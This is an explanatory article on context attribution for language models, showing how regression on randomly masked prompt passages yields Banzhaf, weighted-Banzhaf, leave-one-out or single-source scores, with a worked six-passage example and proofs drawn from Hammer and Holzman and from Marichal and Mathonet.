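# Regression on Random Context Masks and Its Relation to Shapley and Banzhaf Values

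## How deleting random passages produces a score for each passage

Language models often answer questions using text placed in their prompt, called the context, such as a Wikipedia article or search results. Context attribution is the task of working out which parts of the context led the model to give a particular response. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) defines the task as finding what caused the response, whether or not it supports what the model wrote. A sentence that the model misread and turned into a false claim should therefore score highly, but a sentence that confirms a claim should score zero if the model already knew the fact from training and would have written the same thing without it.

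A common way to score each passage is to delete random parts of the context many times, measure how likely the original response remains each time, and fit a linear model to the results. Each passage's coefficient is its importance score. These coefficients are closely related to two older quantities, the Banzhaf value from the study of voting and the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. The method may yield either value or neither, depending on how the analyst samples the deletions and weights the fit, and a passage can rank first under one choice and near the bottom under another.

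### From deletions to coefficients

The procedure starts after the model has answered a query with the whole context in its prompt. It keeps the wording of that answer fixed throughout and never has the model generate another.

The analyst then cuts the context into d units, called sources. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly use sentences, but a source could also be a whole document or a single word. A mask is a list of d zeros and ones, with a 1 for each source to keep and a 0 for each source to delete. To apply a mask, they remove the text of the deleted sources and join what remains. This can change the meaning of the remaining text. For example, if a passage says that John is in Boston, then that Charlie is in New York, then "He sometimes visits San Francisco", deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "He" refer to John. Part of a source's score can therefore come from how its deletion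 changes the meaning of a neighbouring source.

For each mask the analyst runs the model once on the shortened context, the query and the old response, and reads off the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in that response. The product of these is f(v), the probability that the model would have produced the very same response under mask v. The response score g is usually the log-odds of that probability:

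g(v) = log [ f(v) / (1 − f(v)) ]

A probability of 50% gives log-odds of 0, one a little over 99.5% gives 5.4, and one just under 0.1% gives −7. Cohen-Wang and colleagues thought log-odds were a more natural target for a regression than probabilities, because log-odds can take any value while probabilities must lie between 0 and 1.

Last comes the fit. The linear surrogate is a model of the form

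ĝ(v) = β₀ + β₁v₁ + β₂v₂ + …

with one coefficient β per source and a constant β₀. Regression picks the values that bring ĝ close to the recorded scores. Since each v is 0 or 1, a source's coefficient is the amount by which the predicted score rises when that source is present, whatever else is there.

ContextCite is the standard example of this method. Cohen-Wang and colleagues draw masks uniformly from all 2^d possible ones by flipping a fair coin for each source. They fit the surrogate with LASSO, a form of linear regression whose penalty on large coefficients sets many small ones to exactly zero. In one test, Llama-3-8B, a model from Meta, answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, and the researchers used 32 masks. Ordinary least squares cannot determine 99 unknowns (98 weights and an intercept) from 32 observations, so the penalty is needed. The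 response depended mainly on two sentences. When the researchers plotted predicted against actual scores, the points fell into four clusters, one for each combination of those two sentences being present or absent. A linear surrogate suits this case very well because removing both sentences lowered the score by about as much as the two separate removals added together.

The analyst can use the same runs to attribute any part of the response. To attribute one sentence, the analyst records its probability given everything the model had written before it. As a result, if a response gives a man's birth year and then his age, the passage with the birth year may get no credit for the age, because the age follows from the sentence before it.

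### Marginal contributions and ways to average them

A coefficient is a single number, but deleting a source seldom has a single effect. Write g(S) for the response score when exactly the sources in the set S remain. The marginal contribution of source i to S is the change from adding it:

g(S ∪ {i}) − g(S)

where S contains only other sources. Each source has 2^(d−1) of these, one for every set of the others. In a case like the Antarctica one they are all nearly equal and it hardly matters how anyone averages them. Elsewhere it matters a great deal.

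A semivalue is an average of a source's marginal contributions whose weights depend only on how many other sources are in S:

semivalue of i = Σ w(|S|) × [g(S ∪ {i}) − g(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of other sources, |S| is the number of sources in S, and the weights over all the sets add up to 1. *Value theory without efficiency* (Dubey, Neyman and Weber, 1981) introduced this class, which includes three familiar scores, by dropping one of the conditions that together uniquely determine the Shapley value.

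The leave-one-out score puts all the weight on the largest set. It is the source's marginal contribution when everything else is present:

leave-one-out score of i = g(all sources) − g(all sources except i)

The Banzhaf value gives every set the same weight:

Banzhaf value of i = (1 / 2^(d−1)) × Σ [g(S ∪ {i}) − g(S)]

John Banzhaf published the Banzhaf value in the 1960s as a measure of voting power, an idea Lionel Penrose had proposed in 1946. In a yes-or-no vote, a voter's marginal contribution is 1 when their support turns defeat into victory and 0 otherwise. The Banzhaf value averages this contribution over all combinations of the other voters, so it is the share of combinations in which the voter's support decides the outcome.

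The Shapley value gives every set size the same total weight and then divides that weight equally among the sets of that size. With C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things out of n, it is

Shapley value of i = (1/d) × Σ [g(S ∪ {i}) − g(S)] / C(d−1, |S|)

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide what a group of players earns together. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". That description also fits the Banzhaf value, but the two values use different random coalitions. For the Banzhaf value, each other player joins the coalition independently with probability 1/2. For the Shapley value, the players arrive one by one in a random order, and the coalition is everyone who arrived before the player being scored.

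With six sources, each source has 32 possible sets of other sources, and the table below shows the weight on each set. The table adds the single-source score, g({i}) − g(no sources), which is the effect of a source on its own and is also a semivalue.

| Other sources present | Number of sets | Single-source | Leave-one-out | Banzhaf | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/32 | 1/6 |
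| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5/32 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10/32 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10/32 | 1/6 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5/32 | 1/6 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/32 | 1/6 |

Dubey and colleagues dropped the efficiency condition, which requires the scores of all the sources to sum to the response score with the full context minus the response score with no context. The Shapley value satisfies this condition because it averages each source's contribution over random orders of adding the sources. In any order, the changes in response score as the sources are added one by one sum to this difference, so the average contributions do too.

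The Banzhaf value and the leave-one-out score lack efficiency, meaning that the players' scores need not sum to what all the players earn together. In *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022) describe a game with three players who earn 7, 11 and 14 alone. Players 1 and 2 together earn 18, players 1 and 3 earn 21, players 2 and 3 earn 23, and all three earn 25. The Shapley values are 5.33, 8.33 and 11.33, which sum to 25. From the same payoffs, the Banzhaf values are 5.75, 8.75 and 11.75, which sum to 26.25, and the leave-one-out scores are 2, 4 and 7, which sum to 13.

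How much this matters depends on the use. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022), a paper on scoring training examples, repeats an argument that machine learning can do without efficiency because many applications use only the ranking. That seems right for finding the one poisoned passage in a context or discarding the least useful half. It is less convincing for dividing a payment among publishers, where scores that add up to 26.25 instead of 25 are awkward, though rescaling would fix the total.

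The other conditions hold for every semivalue. A source that always changes g by the same amount gets that amount as its score. Two sources with interchangeable effects get equal scores. If g is a sum of parts, the analyst can score the sources for each part separately and add the results.

Some researchers still aim to estimate the leave-one-out score. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that estimates it for every token at once. Under a smoothness condition on the model, the number of model evaluations needed for a given accuracy does not grow with the length of the prompt. The paper groups fitted surrogates with heuristics that have no formal guarantee and can fail when pieces of context interact nonlinearly. That is fair if the goal is to estimate the leave-one-out score, but a surrogate fitted to fair-coin masks, which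 delete about half the context each time, may estimate a different quantity well.

### Six sources

An invented context of six sources makes the differences concrete. A1, A2 and A3 all state the same fact. B and C are useful only together: B might say that the committee's chair is the member for Leith, and C who the member for Leith is. E helps a little, independently of the rest. The response score is

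g = −7 + 6.6 (if any A is kept) + 4 (if B and C are both kept) + 1.8 (if E is kept)

| Sources kept | g | Probability of the response |
|---|---|---|
| all six | 5.4 | 0.996 |
| all but A1 | 5.4 | 0.996 |
| all but E | 3.6 | 0.973 |
| all but B | 1.4 | 0.802 |
| A1 only | −0.4 | 0.401 |
| B, C and E | −1.2 | 0.231 |
| B only | −7 | 0.001 |
| none | −7 | 0.001 |

Neither pattern is unusual. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) points out that documents retrieved for the same query tend to overlap in content. *MaxShapley* (2025), which proposes a way to share credit among the sources behind an AI-written search answer, starts from the observation that these sources both repeat and complete one another. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that a linear surrogate will become unfaithful when many sources contain the same information, because the response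 then changes only when every copy is removed. They suggest checking the surrogate's predictions on a few held-out masks.

A leave-one-out score is the drop in g when one passage is deleted from the full context, where g is 5.4. Deleting A1 leaves g unchanged because A2 and A3 still state the same fact, so A1 scores 0, as do A2 and A3. Deleting B lowers g to 1.4, so B scores 4, as does C. E scores 1.8. A single-source score is the rise in g when one passage is added to the empty context, where g is −7. Adding A1 raises g to −0.4, so A1 scores 6.6, as do A2 and A3. B and C each score 0, and E again scores 1.8.

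| Source | Leave-one-out | Single-source |
|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, A3 (each) | 0 | 6.6 |
| B, C (each) | 4 | 0 |
| E | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Sum over all six | 9.8 | 21.6 |

The leave-one-out and single-source columns rank the passages in exactly opposite orders. Efficient scores would sum to 5.4 − (−7) = 12.4, but neither column has that total. Leave-one-out omits the repeated fact and counts the B–C pair twice, while the single-source column counts the fact three times and omits the pair.

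Deleting sentences one at a time cannot distinguish an irrelevant sentence from a duplicated one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used this test to show that responses depend on a handful of sentences, counting those whose removal changed the response's probability by a factor of at least two. No sentence in the six-source context would meet that threshold, since even removing B only lowers the probability from 0.996 to 0.802. Yet removing all six makes the response nearly impossible. Their finding may well hold for most of the contexts they tried.

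Every other semivalue gives scores between those in the two columns. E always gets 1.8 because its marginal contribution never varies, so it can serve as a fixed point for comparison. The three As each score 6.6 times the total weight on sets that contain neither of the other two As. B and C each score 4 times the total weight on sets that contain the other. The choice of semivalue therefore affects the scores in this example only through these two total weights.

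Nobody specifies the weights that a regression uses. Without a penalty, regression on masks that keep each source with probability 1/2 gives neither column of weights. Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024) proved in *Kernel Banzhaf* that least squares over all 2^d masks, each counted equally, returns every source's Banzhaf value, however nonlinear g is.

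## Why fair-coin masks and unweighted regression give Banzhaf values

The result depends on fair coins making all 2^d masks equally likely. In a table with one row per mask and a column of zeros and ones for each source, half the rows keep source i and half delete it. Within each half, every other source is present in exactly half of the rows, so comparing the two halves isolates the effect of source i.

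### From least squares to the Banzhaf value

Unweighted regression chooses the constant and the coefficients that make this sum as small as possible, with every mask counted once:

Σ [g(v) − β₀ − β₁v₁ − β₂v₂ − …]²

The quantity in brackets is the residual, the difference between the recorded score and the surrogate's prediction. *Approximations of Pseudo-Boolean Functions; Applications to Game Theory* (Hammer and Holzman, 1992) solves the problem using little more than averages.

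At the best fit, no change to β₀ or any other coefficient can reduce the sum of squared residuals. Changing β₀ shifts every prediction by the same amount, so the residuals must average zero over all masks; otherwise some shift would reduce the sum. Changing βᵢ shifts only the predictions for masks that keep source i, so the residuals must also average zero over those masks, and therefore over the masks that delete source i. So the surrogate has the same average as g within each of these two groups.

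Now subtract the second average from the first. For the surrogate the difference is βᵢ alone, because every other source adds half its coefficient to both averages and cancels out. So

βᵢ = (mean of g over masks that keep i) − (mean of g over masks that delete i)

The usual regression formula gives the same result. When the columns are uncorrelated, each coefficient is the covariance of g with that column divided by the column's variance. A fair coin coded as 0 or 1 has variance 1/4, and the covariance is 1/4 of the difference between the mean of g when the column is 1 and its mean when the column is 0. The coefficient therefore equals that difference.

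The last step pairs up the masks. Each mask that deletes source i has a twin that keeps it and is otherwise identical. There are 2^(d−1) such pairs, and the change in g within a pair is one marginal contribution of source i. A difference between two means over paired masks equals the mean of the differences, so

βᵢ = (1 / 2^(d−1)) × Σ [g(S ∪ {i}) − g(S)]

This is the Banzhaf value. The constant follows from the requirement that the average prediction equal the average score:

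β₀ = (mean of g over all masks) − ½ × (sum of all the coefficients)

In practice an analyst fits the regression to a random sample of masks, whose columns are only roughly balanced. If the fit has no penalty, the coefficients approach the Banzhaf values as the number of masks grows. The analyst could also skip the regression and, for each source, subtract the average output of the runs that exclude it from the average output of the runs that include it. Wang and Jia estimate Banzhaf values this way and call the method maximum sample reuse, because every run counts towards every source's score. The two methods agree exactly on the full set of masks but not on a sample, where Liu and colleagues found regression more accurate.

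### Coding the masks as plus and minus one half

Liu and colleagues set up the regression slightly differently. In their Theorem 3.1, they code each kept source as +1/2 and each deleted source as −1/2, and their surrogate has no constant term.

Their proof takes a few lines. Multiply a column by itself, row by row, and the products are all 1/4, which add up to 2^(d−2). Multiply two different columns and half the products are +1/4 and half are −1/4, which add up to zero. In matrix notation, with A for the table of entries and I for the identity matrix, AᵀA = 2^(d−2) I. The equations for the coefficients therefore separate, and each one has a direct solution:

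βᵢ = (1 / 2^(d−2)) × Σ (+½ or −½) × g(v)

Factoring out the one half leaves the sum of g over masks that keep the source minus the sum over masks that delete it, all divided by 2^(d−1), which is again the Banzhaf value.

The constant is unnecessary here because each column sums to zero, so adding a fixed number to g does not change the coefficients. It is necessary when masks are coded as zeros and ones. In the six-source example, omitting it with that coding would cut E's coefficient from 1.8 to about 0.46. Liu and colleagues also draw masks in complementary pairs, where the second mask keeps exactly what the first deletes, so every column sums to zero even in a small sample.

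### The six-source example

Over all 64 masks of the six-source example, the response score averages 0.675. The table gives the two averages for each source and the difference between them.

| Source | Mean g with the source | Mean g without it | Coefficient (Banzhaf value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, A3 (each) | 1.5 | −0.15 | 1.65 |
| B, C (each) | 1.675 | −0.325 | 2.0 |
| E | 1.575 | −0.225 | 1.8 |

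Averaging the marginal contributions gives the same numbers. A1 adds 6.6 only when the mask deletes both A2 and A3, a quarter of the time, so its average contribution is 6.6 / 4 = 1.65. B adds 4 when the mask keeps C, half the time, so its average is 2. E always adds 1.8.

The Banzhaf values rank B and C first, E next and the As last. Leave-one-out scores give the same order, but with much wider gaps. The coefficients sum to 10.75, while the full context raises g by 12.4 over the empty one. The missing 1.65 all comes from the repeated fact, which is worth 6.6 although the coefficients of the three As sum to only 4.95. The coefficients of B and C sum to 4, the pair's full worth.

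The shortfall grows with the number of copies. If ten sources stated the fact, each would matter only when the mask deleted the other nine, which happens on average once in 512 masks. Each copy would score about 0.013 and the ten scores would sum to about 0.13, although deleting all ten would still lower g by 6.6. A few dozen random masks would probably all keep at least one copy of the fact. When information is heavily repeated, a low coefficient from fair-coin masks is therefore weak evidence that the model ignored the passage.

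How the analyst divides the context into sources also affects the scores. Banzhaf values are 2-efficient, meaning that if the analyst merges two sources into one, the new source's score equals the sum of the old two. Merging B and C gives a source that scores 4. Merging A1 and A2 gives one that scores 3.3, as 2-efficiency requires, but it also doubles A3's score from 1.65 to 3.3, because A3 now has one other copy instead of two. Scoring paragraphs instead of sentences can therefore change the score of a passage that the analyst left alone.

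Hammer and Holzman discuss two ways to make the scores sum to the total. One multiplies every score by the same factor, here 12.4 / 10.75, which makes each A worth about 1.90, B and C 2.31 each, and E 2.08. The other adds the same amount to every score, here 0.275, and gives the best least-squares fit among linear functions that match g exactly at the full and empty contexts. However, adding would also give a share of the missing amount to a seventh source that had no effect on the response, whereas multiplying would leave that source's score at zero.

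### What the coefficient means as an experiment

Flipping a separate coin for each source makes attribution a randomised experiment. Each source acts as a treatment, and the masks that include it do not differ systematically in any other way from those that leave it out. Its coefficient is therefore the average treatment effect, meaning the average change in the response score that the source causes. Observing which passages tend to appear alongside a given answer would not isolate this effect, because relevant passages often appear together.

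The result applies to contexts missing about half their sources, because those are the contexts the analyst tested. In the Antarctica example, more than 95% of masks keep between 39 and 59 of the 98 sentences. The model wrote its response from the full context, which has a one in 2^98 chance of being drawn.

The effect of deleting a source from the full context can differ greatly from its coefficient. B's coefficient is 2.0, but deleting B lowers g by 4 because C is present in the full context. A1's coefficient is 1.65, but deleting A1 leaves g unchanged. Running the model once without a passage is the better way to test whether the response would hold up without it. The coefficient is more useful for finding passages that matter in a range of contexts, including duplicates that single deletions miss.

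Hammer and Holzman compare their best linear approximation to a tangent in calculus. A tangent matches a curve's value and slope at one point and may be far off elsewhere. The best linear approximation matches the function's average value and average slope over all the masks, and may be wrong at every one of them. Leave-one-out scores are more like a tangent at the full context.

### Why a poor fit does not change the meaning

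The derivation does not assume that g is linear, so the coefficients are exactly the Banzhaf values even when the surrogate fits g poorly. In the six-source example, g is far from linear, and the surrogate accounts for only 57% of its variance across the 64 masks. The surrogate predicts 6.05 for the full context, where the true score is 5.4, and −4.7 for the empty context, where the true score is −7.

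Centred coding shows why. Let s be +1 when the mask keeps a source and −1 when it deletes it. The joint effect of B and C, which is 4 when both are present and 0 otherwise, is then

1 + s_B + s_C + s_B × s_C

The product s_B × s_C is the interaction between the two sources, the part of their effect that no sum of separate effects can reproduce. The product is +1 on half the masks that keep B and −1 on the other half, and the same is true of the masks that delete B. It is therefore uncorrelated with B's own term, so omitting it from the fit doesn't change B's coefficient. Changing s_B from −1 to +1 raises the fitted total by 2, which is B's Banzhaf value. For this pair, the linear surrogate is off by exactly 1 on every mask, and the errors average to zero.

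Marichal and Mathonet (2014), in *Influence and Interaction Indexes for Pseudo-Boolean Functions*, use the general version of this fact. Under fair-coin masks, the products of centred columns, one for each subset of the sources, are uncorrelated with one another, and any response score is a weighted sum of them. A linear fit keeps the constant and the single-source terms and discards the rest. Marichal and Mathonet show that a source gets the same coefficient even when it is the only variable in the regression, so leaving out other sources does not change its coefficient when the analyst uses all the masks.

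Coding with zeros and ones gives the same coefficients as centred columns when the surrogate is linear, but the coefficients can differ once the analyst adds interactions. The product of two zero-one columns is 1 only when the mask keeps both sources, so it is correlated with each of them. Adding a column for B times C to the zero-one regression lowers B's coefficient from 2.0 to 0, which is B's effect when C is absent, and the new column gets a coefficient of 4. If the analyst added every possible product, each source's own coefficient would become its single-source score. With centred columns, B's coefficient stays at 2.0 whatever products the analyst adds.

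A clear meaning does not guarantee a useful number. B's coefficient is 2.0, but B never adds 2 to anything; it adds 0 or 4. An average can also hide effects of opposite sign. Hammer and Holzman work through this function of five variables:

8 − x₁ + 5x₂ − x₁x₅ + 4x₃x₅ − 6x₂x₄x₅ + 2x₁x₂x₃x₄

Its best linear approximation gives x₅ a coefficient of 0, but adding x₅ changes the function's value by amounts from −7 to +4, depending on which other variables are present. They prove that a variable that never has any effect must get a coefficient of 0, and that one that never lowers the function cannot get a negative coefficient. Neither statement holds in reverse. For example, x₅ gets a coefficient of 0 even though it has an effect. A coefficient near zero is much better evidence that a passage was irrelevant if the surrogate also predicts well on held-out masks.

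### Who proved it, and for which functions

Sources disagree about how much Hammer and Holzman proved. Liu and colleagues write that Hammer and Holzman's regression recovers Banzhaf values only when the score is binary and monotone, meaning that it is always 0 or 1 and never falls when a player joins. They present their own formulation as the first to recover the values exactly for any score. If they were right, the older theorem would not apply to log-odds. But Marichal and Mathonet cite the theorem as earlier work on a result they state for every real-valued function. *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (2016) also credits Hammer and Holzman with showing that the unconstrained, equally weighted fit yields the Banzhaf value, and does not limit the result to binary, monotone scores.

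Hammer and Holzman's 1992 paper supports the general reading. Its Theorem 2.3 covers all pseudo-Boolean functions, which assign a real number to each list of zeros and ones, so it applies to response scores. It shows that the best linear approximation is the only linear function with the same average value and average first derivatives as the original. The first derivative with respect to a variable is the change in the function when that variable switches from 0 to 1, which is a marginal contribution. The coefficients are therefore average marginal contributions over all subsets, whether or not the function is binary.

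The restriction appears later, in Corollary 3.1, which applies the theorem to voting games and names the Banzhaf power index. Those games are binary and monotone by definition. For other games, Hammer and Holzman use "Banzhaf value" for a version rescaled to sum to the total. The narrower reading may have arisen because a reader looking only for Banzhaf's name could easily miss that the general theorem already contains the modern, unscaled value.

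The binary case is older still. Hammer and Holzman trace it to research on electrical switching circuits, where Coleman derived the coefficients of the best linear approximation in 1961. In 1965, Kaplan and Winder pointed out that these were the same as the Chow parameters, which engineers already knew. Liu and colleagues mainly add a practical method. Their plus-or-minus-one-half regression has the same coefficients as the older regression with a constant term, but they show how to solve it from a small sample of masks and prove bounds on the error.

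### Whether the Banzhaf value's robustness carries over

Wang and Jia prefer the Banzhaf value for a separate reason. Of all semivalues, its rankings are the hardest for noise to overturn. Their players are training examples, and the score U(S) of a set S is the accuracy of a model trained on it. Training is random, so the same set can give a different accuracy each time. They scored 20 images, five of them mislabelled, in five runs that differed only in the random seed. The average rank correlation between runs was about 0.001 for leave-one-out scores, 0.038 for Shapley values and 0.856 for Banzhaf values.

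Their theorem concerns pairs of examples that the true scores clearly separate. Fix a threshold τ above zero. Example i must beat example j by at least τ on average at every set size:

average of [U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S ∪ {j})] ≥ τ

where the average runs over all sets S of a given size that contain neither example. The safety margin is the size of the smallest error in the scores that could tie or reverse such a pair. Wang and Jia measure the error as the length of the vector that lists the errors on all 2^n sets, where n is the number of examples. Theorem 4.6 states that the Banzhaf value has the largest safety margin of any semivalue:

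safety margin of the Banzhaf value = τ × 2^(n/2 − 1)

The leave-one-out score has a margin of τ, and the Shapley value has a margin below τ × (n − 1). With n = 20 examples, the margins are 512τ for Banzhaf, about 13τ for Shapley and τ for leave-one-out.

Semivalues tolerate different amounts of noise because some spread their weight over more scores than others. A leave-one-out comparison of two examples depends on only two differing scores, so errors in those two are enough to overturn it. If the two examples' values differ by τ, the smallest error that overturns a Banzhaf comparison shifts every score for a set containing exactly one of the examples by τ/2 in the wrong direction. The same reasoning suggests that the published constants are too large by a factor of √2. Two leave-one-out values that differ by τ become equal when each underlying accuracy moves by τ/2, and that error has length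 τ/√2, not τ. This factor affects every semivalue, so the Banzhaf value still tolerates the most noise. It ties with some semivalues that weight odd and even set sizes differently, which Wang and Jia set aside because there is no natural reason to use them.

Little of this carries over to context attribution. Because the response is fixed, running the same mask twice gives the same g apart from small numerical differences. The randomness that changed the rankings of training examples is mostly absent, though it would return if the analyst generated and scored a new response for each mask.

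The remaining variation comes from which masks the analyst draws, and the theorem does not cover it. The safety margin applies to exact semivalues computed from all 2^n scores. Wang and Jia did not define one for estimates from a sample, because it would depend on the estimation method as well as the semivalue.

Even if g were noisy, the theorem would also be limited to pairs in which one source has a larger average marginal contribution than the other at every set size. Every semivalue ranks the same source higher in such a pair, so the theorem compares only how well different semivalues preserve an order that is the same under all of them. In the six-source example, B and A1 are not such a pair. The table shows B's average marginal contribution minus A1's for each number of other sources present.

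| Other sources present, besides A1 and B | B's average lead over A1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | −6.6 |
| 1 | −2.3 |
| 2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 4.0 |

A1 is ahead in sparse contexts and B in fuller ones. Fair-coin masks put most of their weight on the middle rows, and B comes out ahead by 0.35. No safety margin guarantees this lead. It also depends on the coin's bias, because masks that delete more of the context give more weight to the rows where A1 is ahead.

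## How the keep probability changes which passages score highly

An analyst can keep each source with any probability p between 0 and 1, not just 0.5, and run the same unweighted regression. The coefficients are averages over nearly complete contexts when p is high and over sparse contexts when p is low. In the six-source example, lowering p from 0.5 to 0.44 reverses the whole ranking of sources.

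### The derivation with a biased coin

If each source is kept independently with probability p, a given mask that keeps k of the d sources has probability p^k × (1 − p)^(d−k). Over many masks, the regression therefore minimises the sum of squared residuals weighted by these probabilities. Ding and colleagues solved this weighted problem, and Marichal and Mathonet (2010) later worked out what its coefficients measure in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*.

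The fair-coin argument needs only one change. Every other source now appears in a share p of the masks that keep source i, and in the same share of the masks that delete it, so it still cancels out. The coefficient βᵢ is again the difference between the mean of g in the two groups. Because the coins are independent, that difference is an average of source i's marginal contributions:

βᵢ = Σ p^|S| × (1 − p)^(d−1−|S|) × [g(S ∪ {i}) − g(S)]

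This is the p-weighted Banzhaf value. At p = 1/2 every set gets the weight 1/2^(d−1), which gives back the ordinary Banzhaf value.

Marichal and Mathonet also let each source have its own keep probability. The coefficient of source i then depends on the other sources' probabilities but not on its own. If the masks keep A2 with probability 0.9 and A3 with probability 0.5, A1 scores 6.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.33 instead of 1.65, however often they keep A1 itself. An analyst who protects one passage from deletion, perhaps because it is the document's title, therefore changes the scores of passages that repeat or depend on it.

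The coefficient is also a slope. Take the average response score over all masks and treat it as a function of the keep probabilities. The coefficient of source i is the rate at which this average rises as the analyst raises source i's keep probability. If all the sources share one p, the coefficients sum to the rate at which the average rises with p. In the six-source example the average is

−7 + 6.6 × [1 − (1 − p)³] + 4p² + 1.8p

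and its slope is 10.75 at p = 0.5, as before, but 9.2 at p = 0.9 and 18.6 at p = 0.1. The average climbs by 12.4 in total as p goes from 0 to 1, so at some p in between the coefficients must sum to exactly 12.4. Here that happens near p = 0.38, though a matching total does not turn the coefficients into Shapley values.

As p approaches 1, almost all the weight goes to the set containing every other source, and the coefficient tends to the leave-one-out score. As p approaches 0, the weight moves to the empty set, and the coefficient tends to the single-source score. Regression cannot estimate the coefficients at exactly p = 0 or p = 1, because every mask would be the same. The analyst can still compute either score directly for all d sources with d + 1 runs of the model.

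In a long context, p has to be very close to 1 before the masks look like single deletions. With 98 sources and p = 0.9, a mask keeps all 97 sources other than source i about once in 27,000 draws, compared with 38% of draws at p = 0.99. The coefficient can get close to the leave-one-out score at a much lower p, because only the sources that interact with source i affect its score.

### The six-source example at different keep probabilities

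A mask deletes both other copies of the repeated fact with probability (1 − p)², so each A scores 6.6(1 − p)². B and C each score 4p, and E scores 1.8 at every p.

| Keep probability | A1, A2, A3 (each) | B, C (each) | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| approaching 1 (leave-one-out) | 0 | 4 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.066 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.594 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 (Banzhaf) | 1.65 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.3 | 3.23 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
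| 0.1 | 5.35 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| approaching 0 (single-source) | 6.6 | 0 | 1.8 |

For the same model and response, an analyst using p = 0.9 would conclude that the model relied on B and C and hardly used the repeated fact, but if they used p = 0.1, they would conclude nearly the opposite.

The order changes within a narrow range of p. As p falls, the As overtake E at about 0.478 and overtake B and C at about 0.468, and then B and C drop below E at 0.45. These points depend on the invented amounts. If the repeated fact were worth 5 instead of 6.6, the As would overtake B and C at about 0.42. Still, at p = 0.5 the scores of these six passages are close enough that a modest sampling error could produce almost any order.

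The surrogate's predictions also change with p. Fitted at p = 0.9, it predicts 5.37 for the full context (true score 5.4) but −3.8 for the empty context (true score −7). Fitted at p = 0.1, it predicts −6.9 for the empty context and 11.8 for the full one. The full-context prediction is far too high because the surrogate adds up three large coefficients for the As, although the model needs the fact only once. The surrogate is reliable for contexts similar to those the masks usually produce.

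### Repeated passages and jointly needed passages

The pattern in the table is general. If k passages all state a fact that is worth an amount c, each of them matters only when the mask deletes the other k − 1:

score of each copy = c × (1 − p)^(k−1)

If k passages are useful only together, as in a chain of reasoning steps spread over several documents, each matters only when the mask keeps the other k − 1:

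score of each jointly needed passage = c × p^(k−1)

The two formulas mirror each other, so one table covers both. The entries are fractions of c.

| Passages in the group | Copies at p = 0.9, or jointly needed at p = 0.1 | Either kind at p = 0.5 | Copies at p = 0.1, or jointly needed at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 0.0625 | 0.656 |
| 10 | 0.000000001 | 0.002 | 0.387 |

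When p is 1/2, a passage that is one of two copies gets the same score as a passage that is one of two needed together. Each gets half the credit for the effect, so the coefficient alone does not show which kind of passage it is. A second set of masks at a higher p would separate the two cases, since the score of a copy falls and the score of a jointly needed passage rises. This takes more runs, but it shows whether the response would survive the loss of one passage in the group.

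Both formulas follow from a more general one in Marichal and Mathonet. Any response score can be written as a constant plus a list of amounts, where each amount belongs to a set of sources and counts only when the mask keeps the whole set. A source's coefficient is then the sum of the amounts for every set that contains it, each multiplied by p once for every other member of the set. For B the only such set is B and C, with the amount 4, which gives 4p. The repeated fact needs several sets: +6.6 for each A alone, −6.6 for each pair of As to correct the double counting, and +6.6 for all three. A1 belongs to one single, two pairs and the triple, so its coefficient is

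6.6 × (1 − 2p + p²) = 6.6(1 − p)²

A passage's score can rise and then fall as p increases. Marichal and Mathonet use the example of a majority vote among three players, where any two are enough to win. The equivalent context has three passages, and the model answers only when it sees at least two, perhaps because it requires a second source. A passage changes the outcome only when the mask keeps exactly one of the other two, so its score is 2p(1 − p). The score is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and 0.18 at both p = 0.1 and p = 0.9. It falls to 0 at both ends of the range, even though the passages matter, because adding one passage to an empty context changes nothing and neither does deleting one from the full context.

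### What high and low keep probabilities cost

The main advantage of a high p is that the masked contexts resemble the context the model actually read. At p = 0.5, the average mask keeps 49 of the 98 sources in the Antarctica example, with a standard deviation of about 5, and fewer than one mask in a billion billion keeps 90 or more. At p = 0.9, the average mask keeps 88, with a standard deviation of 3.

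A high p makes coefficients harder to estimate because the masks hardly vary. A source's column of zeros and ones has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at p = 0.9 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. If the residuals stay the same size, estimating a coefficient equally precisely takes nearly three times as many masks at p = 0.9 as at p = 0.5, and about 25 times as many at p = 0.99. With only 32 masks, about three of the 98 sources would never be deleted at p = 0.9, and about 71 at p = 0.99, so the runs would contain no information about those sources.

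The residuals usually change size as p changes, though. In the six-source example, the surrogate accounts for 57% of the variance in g at p = 0.5 and 94% at p = 0.9, because at 0.9 most masks delete at most one source and the repeated fact almost never disappears. With a large sample of masks, all six coefficients are more precise at 0.9 than at 0.5. The variance formula shows what can go wrong, but it doesn't determine how many runs a given context needs.

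A low keep probability p makes the masked text less coherent. If a sentence refers back to an earlier one, as "He" refers to Charlie in the Boston example, a mask that keeps the later sentence drops the earlier one with probability 1 − p. This probability is 10% at p = 0.9, 50% at p = 0.5 and 90% at p = 0.1. At p = 0.1, a 98-sentence article shrinks to about ten scattered sentences, and the model's output on them may have little to do with how it used the full article. A response that depends on two sentences together is also hard to study at this p, because only one mask in a hundred keeps both. Masking paragraphs instead of sentences would keep most references intact, but the scores would be coarser.

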